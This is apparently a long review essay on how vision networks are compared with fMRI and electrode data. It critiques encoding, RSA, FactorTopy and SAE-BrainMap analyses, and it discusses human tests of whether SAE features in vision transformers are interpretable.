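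Höfling and colleagues cite *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers et al., 2023) for a deeper objection, that claims of brain-likeness usually rest on correlations and rarely face rigorous causal tests. Suppose that most animals in a set of photographs stand on grass. A model that detects grass will predict the activity of a voxel that responds to animals. It might pass the NeuroAI Turing Test on those photographs, because animals and grass usually appear together in them. An experiment with photographs of animals on roads and of empty lawns would show that the model and the voxel respond to different things.

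Feather and colleagues reply that their framework allows controlled experiments, since a researcher can choose any measure and any images. They add that comparing individuals gives such experiments a standard they otherwise lack. This reply works for the framework as a whole, but in making it they concede that a model's passing the test on uncontrolled photographs is weak evidence about mechanism.

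They also answer a claim by Malhotra and Bowers that models predict inferior temporal cortex largely by processing image backgrounds. The neurons there carry information about more than an object's category, so a model that predicts background-related activity may be predicting something the brain represents. That defence would support a general match between the model and the region, but not the claim that the model recognises objects as people do.

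Linsley and colleagues raise a different problem in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025). For years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted brain activity better. According to Höfling and colleagues, that relationship no longer holds, which suggests that recent networks improve by finding solutions the brain does not use. If so, researchers cannot expect progress in AI to produce better brain models automatically.

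Feather and colleagues use similar evidence to make a different argument, that researchers have not been tuning models to the benchmarks. They argue that tuning would have kept scores rising, but on several benchmarks scores have levelled off or fallen. Both arguments can hold, because scores that stop rising suggest that nobody has gamed the measure and also that newer networks are not becoming more like the brain in the ways it detects.

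### How much of the problem is fMRI

Changing one part of a comparison at a time gives some idea of where the ties between models come from. On the same BOLD Moments scans, encoding models reached the pairwise reference in almost every region, while RSA did not reach it in any. The apparent success in matching another brain therefore depends heavily on flexible fitting. RSA still left several models tied in most regions, so a stricter measure does not remove all the ties.

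The synthetic-image experiment changed the images but kept the same participants, scanner and regression method. The largest gaps between models at least doubled. The scanner could record the differences between those models, but they had looked similar partly because natural photographs did not bring those differences out.

Models that represent different properties can predict the same fMRI responses if those properties often occur together in natural photographs. Gauthaman and colleagues found dimensions of V1 activity that responded strongly to flowers in vases and to buildings like clock towers. V1 is very unlikely to represent vases or towers, and more likely responds to simple properties that those pictures share, such as the angles of edges. A model of edges and a model of object categories could both predict such a dimension, and more scans of the same photographs would not distinguish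 between the two models.

Ties also appear without fMRI. Feather and colleagues used a common set of electrode recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex and found that, on several measures, a modest feedforward network was nearly as similar to the animals as they were to each other. They concluded that the field should move on to other data. Blood flow doesn't blur electrode recordings, so blur cannot be the only reason models reach this standard.

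fMRI adds limits of its own. Models can tie because they differ only in preferences that are evenly mixed within voxels, or only in timing that a single beta hides. Noise and small groups of participants widen the confidence intervals, which puts more models inside them, although longer scans and more people would help.

Nobody can yet quantify how much fMRI contributes to the ties between models. Doing so would require testing the same models, with the same images and measures, against both fMRI and dense electrode recordings from the same brain region. If the models scored differently on the electrode recordings but tied on the fMRI data, the gap between the two results would show how much of the ability to distinguish models is lost by using fMRI.

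## Studies that explain model features through brain responses

Researchers can also use brain data to interpret a network instead of ranking it. If one part of the network predicts responses in the fusiform face area (FFA) better than the rest does, they infer that this part processes faces.

### Mapping a network onto the cortex

*Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (Yang, Gee and Shi, 2024) presents a tool of this kind called FactorTopy. It works on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass a list of activations for each patch from layer to layer. Another list, the class token, collects information about the whole image. Each position in a list is called a channel.

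For every voxel, FactorTopy learns which place in the image, which layers and which channels best predict the response. Leaving out a constant, the prediction for voxel i is

ŷᵢ = wᵢ · Σₗ ωᵢₗ [(1 − αᵢ) pᵢₗ + αᵢ gₗ]

Here pᵢₗ contains layer l's activations at the voxel's preferred location, gₗ is the class token, and αᵢ sets the balance between them. The layer weights ωᵢₗ sum to 1, and wᵢ contains the channel weights. A voxel with weights of 0.7 on layer 4, 0.2 on layer 5 and 0.1 on layer 6 is shown in layer 4's colour on a map of the cortex. The method also encourages neighbouring voxels to have similar settings.

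Yang and colleagues fitted FactorTopy to three participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Networks that predicted the brain about equally well produced very different maps. In the largest CLIP network, the fit for V1 used layers about 35% of the way through the network, and the fit for the extrastriate body area (EBA), a higher area that responds to bodies, used layers about 88% of the way through. The difference, 0.53, is the network's "hierarchy slope". In the largest version of DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, the corresponding figures were 76% and 92%, a slope of only 0.16. The R² for predicting voxels was still similar, at 0.132 for CLIP and 0.123 for DINOv2.

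The researchers concluded that CLIP's layers follow the brain's hierarchy most closely. They also used the maps to interpret training tasks. The last layer of SAM, a network trained to outline objects, best matched areas in the middle of the hierarchy. They took this as a sign that outlining objects is a mid-level visual task.

Groups of voxels with similar channel weights largely matched known visual areas. Face and body areas used the same channels in several networks. The channels chosen for the fusiform face area (FFA) highlighted faces in photographs, and in DINOv2 they highlighted the faces of fish as well as people.

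These maps usefully summarise where a network holds information that predicts each brain area's responses, but they are weaker evidence about what a layer does. The maps are smooth partly because the method favours similar choices for neighbouring voxels. Transformer layers also pass on much of their input unchanged, so several layers may predict a voxel almost equally well, and a small difference can determine the voxel's colour.

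The R² values look low partly because Yang and colleagues scored predictions against responses to single showings and did not divide by a noise ceiling. If images account for 36% of the variance in a typical voxel's average over three showings, they account for about 16% in a single showing. An R² of 0.13 could be most of what a model could explain, but confirming that would require a noise ceiling for the same voxels.

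Yang and colleagues' boldest conclusion was that networks with a brain-like hierarchy forget less when retrained on a small new dataset. They retrained four networks on photographs of skin lesions or on satellite images, then measured how well each still predicted brain responses. One of them, MAE, had originally learned to fill in hidden patches of images.

| Network (base size) | Hierarchy slope | R² before retraining | R² after skin images | R² after satellite images |
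|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.112 |
| DINOv2 | 0.41 | 0.128 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| MAE | 0.32 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.113 |
| SAM | 0.15 | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.087 |

The results do not fit the conclusion well. DINOv2 had the second-highest slope but lost the most, about a third of its R², while MAE had a lower slope and lost the least. The test also measured how much worse each network became at predicting brain responses, and its original skills may not have declined by the same amount.

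### Matching one feature to each voxel

FactorTopy works with channels, and a channel may store several features in superposition. Mao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with SAE-BrainMap, which separates the features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) before matching them to voxels.

They trained a separate SAE for each layer of six networks, including two versions of CLIP, on ImageNet photographs. For every network except SAM, the SAEs received only the class token. They then took the roughly 9,000 photographs that only one Natural Scenes participant had seen and ran them through each network and its SAEs. This gave each SAE unit a list of activations to compare with each voxel's list of betas.

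They standardised both lists and took their cosine similarity, which for standardised lists equals the correlation. For each voxel, they kept the unit with the highest similarity. The resulting "voxel dictionary" links every voxel to one direction in the network's activation space.

As a check, the researchers looked at the units in the last layer of CLIP's vision transformer that best matched five brain areas. The five photographs that most activated each unit showed faces for the FFA, bodies for the EBA, and scenes, words and food for the other three areas. These categories agree with what neuroscientists already knew about those areas, so the matching picks up real category preferences. But the last layers of MAE and SAM had no such matches for the body, scene and word areas.

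The food unit also resembled early visual cortex. Mao and colleagues suggest that recognising food requires a lot of low-level information. The resemblance may instead arise because food photographs are often close-ups full of colour and texture, which would drive early visual areas whether or not those areas help to recognise food.

### A headline of 0.76 and an average of 0.24

The abstract reports a maximum similarity of 0.76, which is the best match between any unit and any voxel in one participant. Averaged over voxels and participants, the similarity of the best unit from any of the six networks was 0.243. Squaring these similarities gives the share of the variance explained, which is 58% for the best voxel and 6% for the average one.

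The maximum is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. For the participant with the 0.762 match, the highest maximum for any listed network is 0.644, from CLIP's ResNet-50. The best match across all networks should equal the highest of the individual networks' maxima, but it is larger for all eight participants. Mao and colleagues do not explain why. They may have included a network or layer that the table omits, or calculated the two figures differently. Until someone resolves this, 0.644 is the safer figure to cite.

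The average similarity of 0.243 is better than it looks, because noise limits how high it could be and the paper doesn't report that limit. The noise ceiling for a typical visual voxel is about 0.60, so the average is 40% of the ceiling, or about 16% of the explainable variance. This comparison is rough, because the voxels differ and four participants missed some sessions. Even so, the best-matching unit leaves most of a typical voxel's repeatable signal unexplained.

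### Comparing units before they become sparse

SAE-BrainMap compares voxel responses with SAE unit values taken before ReLU, the step that makes those values sparse. The values therefore vary from image to image, even among images that do not contain the feature.

Suppose a "face" unit has values of 1, −1, −3 and −5 before ReLU for photographs of a face, a dog, a street and a plate of food. A voxel's responses to the same photographs are 0.3, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.6, so the correlation between the unit and the voxel is 0.88. After ReLU, the unit's values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the correlation drops to 0.40. Most of the original match came from differences among the three photographs without a human face, and ReLU removes those differences by setting all three values to 0.

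Mao and colleagues left out ReLU so that the standardised activations would match the standardised betas. But researchers usually interpret an SAE unit by looking at the images that activate it, and a label based on those images may not describe the values that produced the match with the voxel. Repeating the comparison after ReLU would show how much this matters.

Without ReLU, each unit is also a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so a linear encoding model could reproduce it exactly, and a well-fitted one should score about as high as the best unit or higher. For CLIP's ResNet-50, however, the encoding models averaged 0.190 and the best units averaged 0.231. Either the encoding models fitted poorly or the two scores came from different images.

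Mao and colleagues treat the encoding models' weights as the "ground truth" for what each voxel does. They used RSA to test whether the voxel dictionary grouped voxels the same way those weights do. The average score was 0.501 for MAE but only 0.188 for CLIP's vision transformer, which the paper uses for its main account of how layers process images.

### Chance matches and shared categories

Picking the best of many units will always produce some similarity. A 12-layer network with 12,288 SAE units per layer has 147,456 to choose from. If N units have nothing to do with a voxel, the best of them will correlate with it over n independent images at about

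√(2 ln N / n)

With 147,456 units and 9,000 images, the highest correlation expected by chance is 0.05. Searching 10,000 voxels as well raises the best chance match across all of them to about 0.07. The average of 0.24 is far higher, so this kind of chance match cannot explain it.

A more serious problem is that many of the 9,000 photographs have similar content, so they are not independent tests. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) grouped the Natural Scenes photographs by the CLIP features of their captions. They found only about 40 clusters, each of which could be described by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis".

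In the extreme case, a unit and a voxel might respond only to the cluster a photograph belongs to, which would leave 40 data points instead of 9,000. If the clusters were equally common and the preferences of units and voxels were unrelated, the best of 147,456 units would typically have a correlation of about 0.64 with a voxel.

Real responses also vary within clusters, and noise weakens the match further. If differences between clusters account for half of each unit's variance and 15% of each voxel's, the expected best match is 0.64 × √(0.5 × 0.15), or about 0.18. Under these assumptions, a search through many units could produce a similarity not far below 0.24 without any agreement within a category. A category-level match is real, but it doesn't identify the property that either system responds to, because a unit for green courts and a voxel for people swinging their arms would both respond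 more strongly to the tennis photographs.

Shirakawa and colleagues tested how much brain decoding depends on these clusters. They trained a decoder to predict CLIP's features from fMRI responses, but left out every training photograph from one cluster, such as skiing. When they tested the decoder on that cluster, its accuracy at identifying the cluster was often 0%. Accuracy was much higher when they trained it on the same number of photographs with the cluster included.

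The decoder still often did better than chance, with predictions closer to a photograph's true features than to those of another test photograph more than half the time. The experiment also predicted model features from brain responses, while SAE-BrainMap compares units with voxels directly. A similar test of SAE-BrainMap would still be informative. Researchers could choose each voxel's unit with all the skiing photographs left out, then check whether the responses of the voxel and the unit rise and fall together across the skiing photographs.

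### The claims about CLIP's layers

Mao and colleagues used the voxel dictionary to describe how CLIP's vision transformer processes an image. At each layer, they calculated the average activation of the unit matched to each voxel and plotted it on a map of the cortex. Units matched to early visual areas were prominent in the first layers, less prominent in the middle layers and prominent again near the end. The researchers concluded that the network turns low-level information into high-level information, such as scenes and bodies, then reconstructs the low-level information.

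The average activation is poor evidence for this account. The researchers chose each unit by correlation, which doesn't depend on the unit's average activation. A unit with activations of 1, 2 and 3 for three images correlates with a voxel exactly as well as a unit with activations of 11, 12 and 13, although the first averages 2 and the second averages 12. A change in colour from one layer to the next may therefore reflect a shift in the activations' baseline instead of a change in what the layer represents. The method also assigns every voxel a unit at every layer, even when no unit matches the voxel well.

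A second problem is that the SAEs for CLIP received only the class token. If information about edges fades from the class token in the middle layers, it may still be present in the patch tokens, and later layers could copy it back into the class token without reconstructing it. Researchers can test this without brain data by training a simple classifier to read the position and angle of edges from each layer, once from the class token and once from the patch tokens.

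The paper also reports that every network's layers follow the visual hierarchy. It labels voxels in early visual areas 0 and voxels in higher areas 1, then scores each network by the cosine between these labels and the numbers of the voxels' best-matching layers. The scores ranged from 0.87 for SAM to 0.94 for CLIP's vision transformer. But a network whose layers don't follow the hierarchy can also score highly. If 80% of the voxels were in higher areas and all voxels matched the same layer, the score would be √0.8, or about 0.89.

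A better test is whether two methods assign the same layers to the same voxels. SAE-BrainMap's layer maps agreed fairly well with FactorTopy's for CLIP, with a cosine similarity of 0.69, but only 0.22 for MAE and for SAM. At least for those two networks, the layer that seems to correspond to a brain area depends heavily on the method.

### Does separating features improve the match with the brain?

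If superposition hides features that networks and brains share, separating those features should raise alignment. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested this prediction in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*.

Their theory concerns scores that pair individual units. Suppose one network has a separate unit for each feature, while each unit in another adds up n features in equal parts. If the features are independent and equally variable, the best-matched units correlate at

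1/√n

With three features per unit, the score is 0.58, even though the two networks contain the same features. The paper proves that the score returns to 1 if a method recovers the features exactly. Exact recovery requires that few features are active at once and that the mixing keeps different combinations of them distinct.

To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers built small networks that had to store 64 artificial features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Each feature was active 10% of the time. They trained two networks of each size from different starting weights. Even for the features that both networks had stored, the arrangements differed, and almost every neuron correlated below 0.5 with its best match in the other network.

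Replacing neurons with SAE features sharply raised the unit-matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered the score for those with 8 neurons, perhaps because the two networks had kept few of the same features. In full-sized image classifiers, SAE features raised the score in the deep layers of both architectures tested, but lowered it in an intermediate layer of a ResNet-50.

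Longon and colleagues used ridge regression to predict responses in higher visual areas from either a network's original activations or its SAE features. They did this for the four Natural Scenes participants who had completed every session. In the first participant, the SAE features improved the normalised correlation by 13.9% for a ResNet-50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. The other three showed similar patterns. When the correlations are squared, these gains correspond to increases of about 30% and 7% in explained variance.

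Separating the units helps even though regression can already recombine them, possibly because of the non-linear step that SAE-BrainMap leaves out. In the earlier example, two units store fur as (1, 0), wheels as (−0.5, 0.87) and printed text as (−0.5, −0.87). A fourth image contains none of these and gives (0, 0). A voxel that responds only to fur has responses of 1, 0, 0 and 0 to the four images. The best weighted sum of the two units, plus a constant, explains 89% of the variance, because it cannot give wheels, text and the empty image the same value while giving fur a higher one. The SAE's fur feature, after ReLU, explains all of the variance.

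The gain in brain prediction fits this account but does not prove it. An SAE gives the regression many more inputs than the original layer, and it may create useful new features instead of recovering ones the network used. Longon and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also found that regression usually did worse when they replaced the units of both networks with SAE features, probably because both SAEs made errors.

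The result supports using SAE features as a group to predict brain responses. It is weaker evidence about any single feature, because the regression spreads its weights over thousands of features, and mixtures of features can predict the responses equally well.

### Encoding models that are easier to read

Other researchers simplify the encoding model itself. In *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models*, Kamali, Suratgar and colleagues (2025) removed the less important filters and connections from AlexNet, then used the smaller network to predict six people's fMRI responses to films. Prediction accuracy hardly changed, but the account of what each voxel responds to became more stable. Two encoding models can therefore predict responses about equally well while one gives a more dependable interpretation.

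*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) replaces the trained network with a readable program. An automated search produced 865 lines of code that turn an image into 9,996 features through 14 explicit computations. The search used LAION-fMRI, a newer dataset in which five people saw 25,052 images, and the researchers kept the Natural Scenes Dataset for a separate test. Testing on a second dataset can expose matches that depend on one dataset's categories.

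Readable features remove the need to guess what the model computes, but they do not show that the brain computes the same thing. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) uses a linear model to link sparse visual "prototypes" to voxels, and states that these prototypes need not correspond to anything the brain implements.

### Breaking down the brain responses themselves

A voxel can mix several preferences, so another approach is to look for patterns across many voxels before assigning labels. *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs and three older methods to break down the responses of each visual area in the Natural Scenes Dataset into patterns that add up to the recorded activity. One of the older methods is independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for patterns whose strengths vary independently.

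To label a pattern, the researchers found the images that produced it most strongly. One AI model captioned these images, and another proposed what they had in common. The researchers used such proposals to build a dictionary of about 1,300 concepts, such as "open mouth" or "surfing", and had an AI model check which ones applied to each image. A pattern's score for a concept is the share of its top images that show the concept, adjusted for rare concepts.

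Each participant saw only about 10,000 photographs, so the researchers added 120,000 more and predicted the responses to them with an image-to-fMRI encoding model. The table gives the average number of concepts, out of about 1,300, that scored above 0.5 for at least one pattern.

| Method | Measured responses only | Measured and predicted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
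| SAE | 104 | 219 |
| SAE and ICA together | 105 | 250 |

The SAE yielded more than twice as many concepts as single voxels did, even with measured responses alone. This is good evidence that patterns across voxels contain distinctions that single voxels blur. But an SAE cannot distinguish two concepts if the relevant neurons are so evenly mixed that each voxel responds the same way to both.

The predicted responses are harder to interpret. They contain no measurement noise, so they can make a weak pattern in the real data easier to see. But everything in them comes from the original scans or from the image features inside the encoding model. If those features separate surfing from swimming more clearly than the brain does, the predicted responses may do so too, and the pattern would then partly describe the encoding model.

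A further test separates the effect on training from the effect on scoring. The table shows the percentage of concepts found above the 0.5 threshold. The first column averages all eight participants, and the others come from the further test, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Method | Trained and scored on measured responses | Trained on both, scored on measured | Trained and scored on both |
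|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 0.9% | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| SAE | 7.9% | 8.2% | 17.4% |

Training on predicted responses helped ICA find patterns that held up in the measured data. It made little difference to the SAEs, whose improvement came mostly from scoring on predicted responses. Some of that improvement may be genuine, because noise can place unrelated photographs among a pattern's top images. The measured score also uses only about ten images per pattern, compared with about 120 for the predicted score.

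Wasserman and colleagues say they verified every interpretation on measured responses, but the final score is the average of the measured and predicted scores. A concept that scored 0.10 on measured responses and 0.95 on predicted ones would pass the 0.5 threshold. Reporting the two scores separately would show which interpretations the measured responses support.

The patterns broadly agree with established knowledge. The FFA matched people and faces, and place areas matched indoor and outdoor scenes. The researchers also checked whether the same concepts appeared in the same area in different people. In the EBA, 61% of concepts were consistent across all eight participants, significantly more than chance. In the FFA, 42% were consistent across all eight, which was also significantly more than chance, but the 73% consistent across pairs of people was not. In three of the nine areas tested,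 consistency did not exceed chance at any group size.

The labels still describe photographs, so a pattern labelled "surfing" might respond to a person with outstretched arms or to a small figure against water. Wasserman and colleagues say that confirming new findings will take targeted experiments, and they offer their method as a way to choose which experiments to run.

### A "face" feature and the fusiform face area

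Suppose an SAE feature in a vision model is most active for photographs of faces and correlates at 0.30 with voxels in the FFA. Either the feature or the voxels could be responding to some other property that occurs together with faces in ordinary photographs, so the correlation doesn't establish that both represent faces.

Bodies are the clearest example. In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, 30 show a face and a body, 5 only a face, 5 only a body and 60 neither. The presence of a face then correlates with the presence of a body at 0.78. If a perfect face detector correlated with an FFA voxel at 0.40, a perfect body detector would correlate with that voxel at 0.31, even if the voxel did not respond to bodies.

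If the model's face feature missed small faces and so correlated with the presence of faces at only 0.75, its expected match with the voxel would be 0.30, lower than the body detector's. A researcher who labeled the voxel with its best-matching feature would then label a face voxel "body".

Photographs chosen to separate faces from bodies would fix this. If equal numbers of them showed both, only a face, only a body, and neither, the perfect face detector would correlate with the voxel at about 0.42 and the body detector at zero. Testing other explanations would require different photographs. The table shows the response that each of four explanations predicts.

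| Test picture | Faces | People | Round, skin-coloured shapes | Close-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a face | high | high | high | high |
| Distant person whose head is behind an umbrella | low | high | low | low |
| Distant face in a black-and-white photograph | high | high | low | low |
| Close-up of a peach | low | low | high | high |
| Close-up of a blue book | low | low | low | high |

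Each explanation predicts a different set of responses. The researcher would run many examples of each type of picture through the model, then show them repeatedly to people during fMRI. If the feature followed the "people" column and the voxels followed the "faces" column, the original match came from people and faces appearing together in images. If both followed the "faces" column, the label would have much better support. Animal faces would also be useful to test, since DINOv2's channels for the FFA also picked out fish.

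A related technique generates test images automatically. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, took a network that predicts fMRI responses and adjusted images to maximise the predicted response of each brain area. For the fusiform face area (FFA), the images developed face-like features. This shows that the network has learned something about the area's preference, which its prediction score alone would not show. But the images maximise only the predicted response, so researchers would have to show them to people in a scanner to find out whether the FFA responds strongly to them.

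Even carefully chosen pictures would not rule out every alternative explanation. For example, faces may attract attention, which could raise the response of a voxel that does not represent faces. A researcher could test this by showing the same pictures while people do a demanding task at the centre of the screen, and checking whether the voxel still responds more strongly to faces.

The voxels might also follow the "people" column because they pool signals from separate groups of neurons for faces and for bodies. Distinguishing one shared code from two separate ones would require recordings from individual neurons.

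## Whether alignment with brains or people predicts interpretability

Researchers use brain data to label model features, hoping to make models easier to understand. Whether brain-like models are easier to understand is a separate question, and answering it requires a measure of understanding that does not come from brain scans. One such measure is whether people who have seen what a feature responds to can recognise it in a new image.

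### Testing whether people understand a feature

For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units from nine models. Participants saw some images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found that people could partly solve this task by elimination. With the strongly activating images replaced by uninformative ones, accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had seemed easier to understand because its original score was 83%, compared with 80% for ViT-B/32. But ResNet-50's score was only 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32's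 was about 26 points above.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed a test with no wrong answer to eliminate. They trained SAEs on the last layer of six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were foundation models, which learn from broad data and serve many purposes. CLIP and SigLIP learn from both images and text. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers chose the three features that contributed most to a classifier's decision, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

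Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image made to activate it. In the locating task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. If p is the share of the photograph with a lower heatmap value than the clicked point, and m is the share with a below-average value, the score is

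s = 0.5 p/m if p is less than m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

For example, if 80% of the photograph is below average, a click at the 95th percentile scores 0.875 and one at the 40th percentile scores 0.25.

In the naming task, participants described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the feature's top photographs (plausibility), and a language model to measure how similar participants' descriptions were to one another (agreement). They analysed 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

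### How the six models ranked

| Model | Locating (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B, which is the same size as the four foundation models, scored higher than all of them on location accuracy, plausibility and agreement between participants. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2's features, but they located those features least accurately and agreed least about what they were. People therefore may not understand a feature even when it seems easy to name.

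Randomly mismatched descriptions and images score about 0.19, so the plausibility scores differ by more than they seem to. CLIP was both a judge and one of the tested models, but six other scoring models gave similar results. The researchers chose features for their importance in labelling ImageNet photographs, which may favour ViT-S and ViT-B because they learned from labels. This problem is harder to rule out. Features chosen for their role in another task, such as judging depth, might produce a different ranking.

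The features also depended partly on the SAE. When the researchers trained a second SAE from a different starting point, only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's features had a close match in the new dictionary. ViT-S and ViT-B still did better when the analysis included only features with a close match.

### What the interpretable models had in common

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that rose and fell with interpretability across the six models. One was locality, or how tightly a feature's activity is concentrated in the image. For a heatmap x with n pixels, they measured it as

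H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

With four pixels, H is 0 if all four are equally active, 0.59 if two are equally active and the other two are inactive, and 1 if only one is active.

They also compared the models with human similarity judgements. Coarse judgements concern broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Fine judgements concern details, such as how similar two species of butterfly look. The table gives the reported correlations.

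| Property of the model | Locating | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality of features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity (THINGS dataset) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse similarity (Levels dataset) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine similarity (NIGHTS dataset) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Fine similarity (Levels dataset) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Relying on the image regions people attend to | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
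| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at dividing a scene into labelled regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Accuracy at grouping parts of the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Locality passes this threshold on all three measures. The way the researchers scored clicks makes this result more convincing, because random clicks usually score lower on concentrated features. A random click scores 0.75 − 0.5m on average, where m is the share of the photograph that is below average. That is 0.5 if m is 50% and 0.35 if m is 80%, and concentrated features usually have a high m.

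But people may also score well by clicking on the main object, whatever the feature is. Repeating the locating task with uninformative example photographs, as Colin and colleagues did with the older test, would show how much this strategy raises scores.

The evidence for coarse similarity is weaker. Colin, Oliver and Serre's shorter paper on the locating experiment, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, lists each model's THINGS score. The full paper describes the 0.84 for locating as a rank correlation, but with these scores it is the ordinary correlation. The rank correlation is 0.77, which is not significant with six models. For agreement, the published scores give an ordinary correlation of 0.58, not 0.85.

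The THINGS scores range from 40.8% for SigLIP to 50.7% for CLIP, on a task where guessing gives 33%. People often disagree about these judgements, and Avitan and Golan put the human noise ceiling at 67.8%, so even CLIP was only about halfway from guessing to the ceiling. DINOv3 scored only 43.3%, but people located its features about as well as CLIP's. Its training encourages local features, which may have made up for its less human-like categories.

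The other correlations are too uncertain to show that a property does not matter. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.92 to 0.60 for the correlation between locating and fine similarity on NIGHTS, and from −0.93 to 0.54 for the one with ImageNet accuracy. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated, but their data are also compatible with a strong trade-off. The data do show that a more capable model is not always easier to understand.

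### A model fine-tuned on human judgements

Comparing one model before and after a change is a better test of cause than comparing six models. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) compared DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on the NIGHTS judgements. Its 119 participants did the same locating task.

| Model | NIGHTS alignment (%) | Locating (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
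|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8 | 71.2 | 84.0 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8 | 78.1 | 83.9 |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned on judgements | 95.5 | 86.8 | 77.0 |

The fine-tuned model's features were significantly easier to locate than those of either other model. NIGHTS alignment did not predict interpretability in the six-model comparison, but those models' NIGHTS scores all lay between 83.5% and 87.8%, so that comparison could not show what happens at 95.5%.

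Locality may also explain both results. Fine-tuning made DINOv2's features more concentrated in the image, and in the six-model study, more concentrated features were also easier to locate. To separate the two explanations, researchers could fine-tune one copy of DINOv2 on people's real judgements and another on shuffled ones, then compare their features. If the shuffled judgements helped as much, agreement with people would not be the cause.

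### From human judgements to fMRI

These experiments measure alignment with people's similarity judgments, not with fMRI responses. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, compared the two. The eight Natural Scenes participants had each arranged the same 100 photographs on a screen, placing similar ones closer together. On average, the similarities in a person's fMRI responses correlated with that person's arrangement at only 0.146.

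Scanner noise explains only part of this gap. The noise-free predictions from each person's encoding model correlated with the arrangement at only 0.198. A model of perceptual similarity adapted to each person reached 0.314 on photographs not used to fit it, so the arrangements contained predictable structure that the fMRI responses did not capture.

Chong and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoding models towards each person's judgements. The correlation rose to 0.377, but accuracy at predicting voxels fell by an average of 9.2%. Training a model to agree better with people can make it worse at predicting their fMRI responses.

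*Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that image models aligned with human judgements improved decoding from brain signals by up to 21%. This is evidence of a link between judgements and brain data, but the experiment did not test whether people understood the models' features.

BlueDot's project *towards behavioral alignment via representation alignment* is about whether image models learn more interpretable features when researchers increase the models' alignment with activity in human visual cortex.

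A similar fMRI score does not guarantee similar interpretability. The base-size versions of CLIP and DINOv2 predicted voxels almost equally well in the FactorTopy study, yet people located CLIP's features more accurately (79.7% compared with 71.0%). One pair of models cannot establish a general rule, and the voxel predictions used many layers while the locating test used only the last.

Comparing more models would help only if their fMRI scores differed enough, and Höfling and colleagues found that many different models tie. Fine-tuning a single model on fMRI responses avoids this problem. A good experiment would also train a control copy on responses assigned to the wrong photographs, then run the locating and naming tests on both copies. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes an automated interpretability score, checked against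 human judgements, that could make it practical to test many fine-tuned models.

### Behaviour-derived dimensions in the brain

Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024), in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, connected behaviour and fMRI without starting from a network's features. They used the same collection of odd-one-out choices as Avitan and Golan, which contains 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people. An earlier model had summarised these choices with 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related", "red" and "round". Each object has a value on every dimension, and people tend to judge objects with similar values as similar.

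Contier and colleagues used the 66 dimensions to predict three other people's fMRI responses to 8,740 photographs. The dimensions predicted activity throughout visual cortex. Face areas responded to the "head-related" dimension, and early visual areas to a "repetitive/spiky" one. Face and body areas depended on relatively few dimensions, while early areas depended on many. The maps for most dimensions were similar across the three people, and largely similar in a second dataset.

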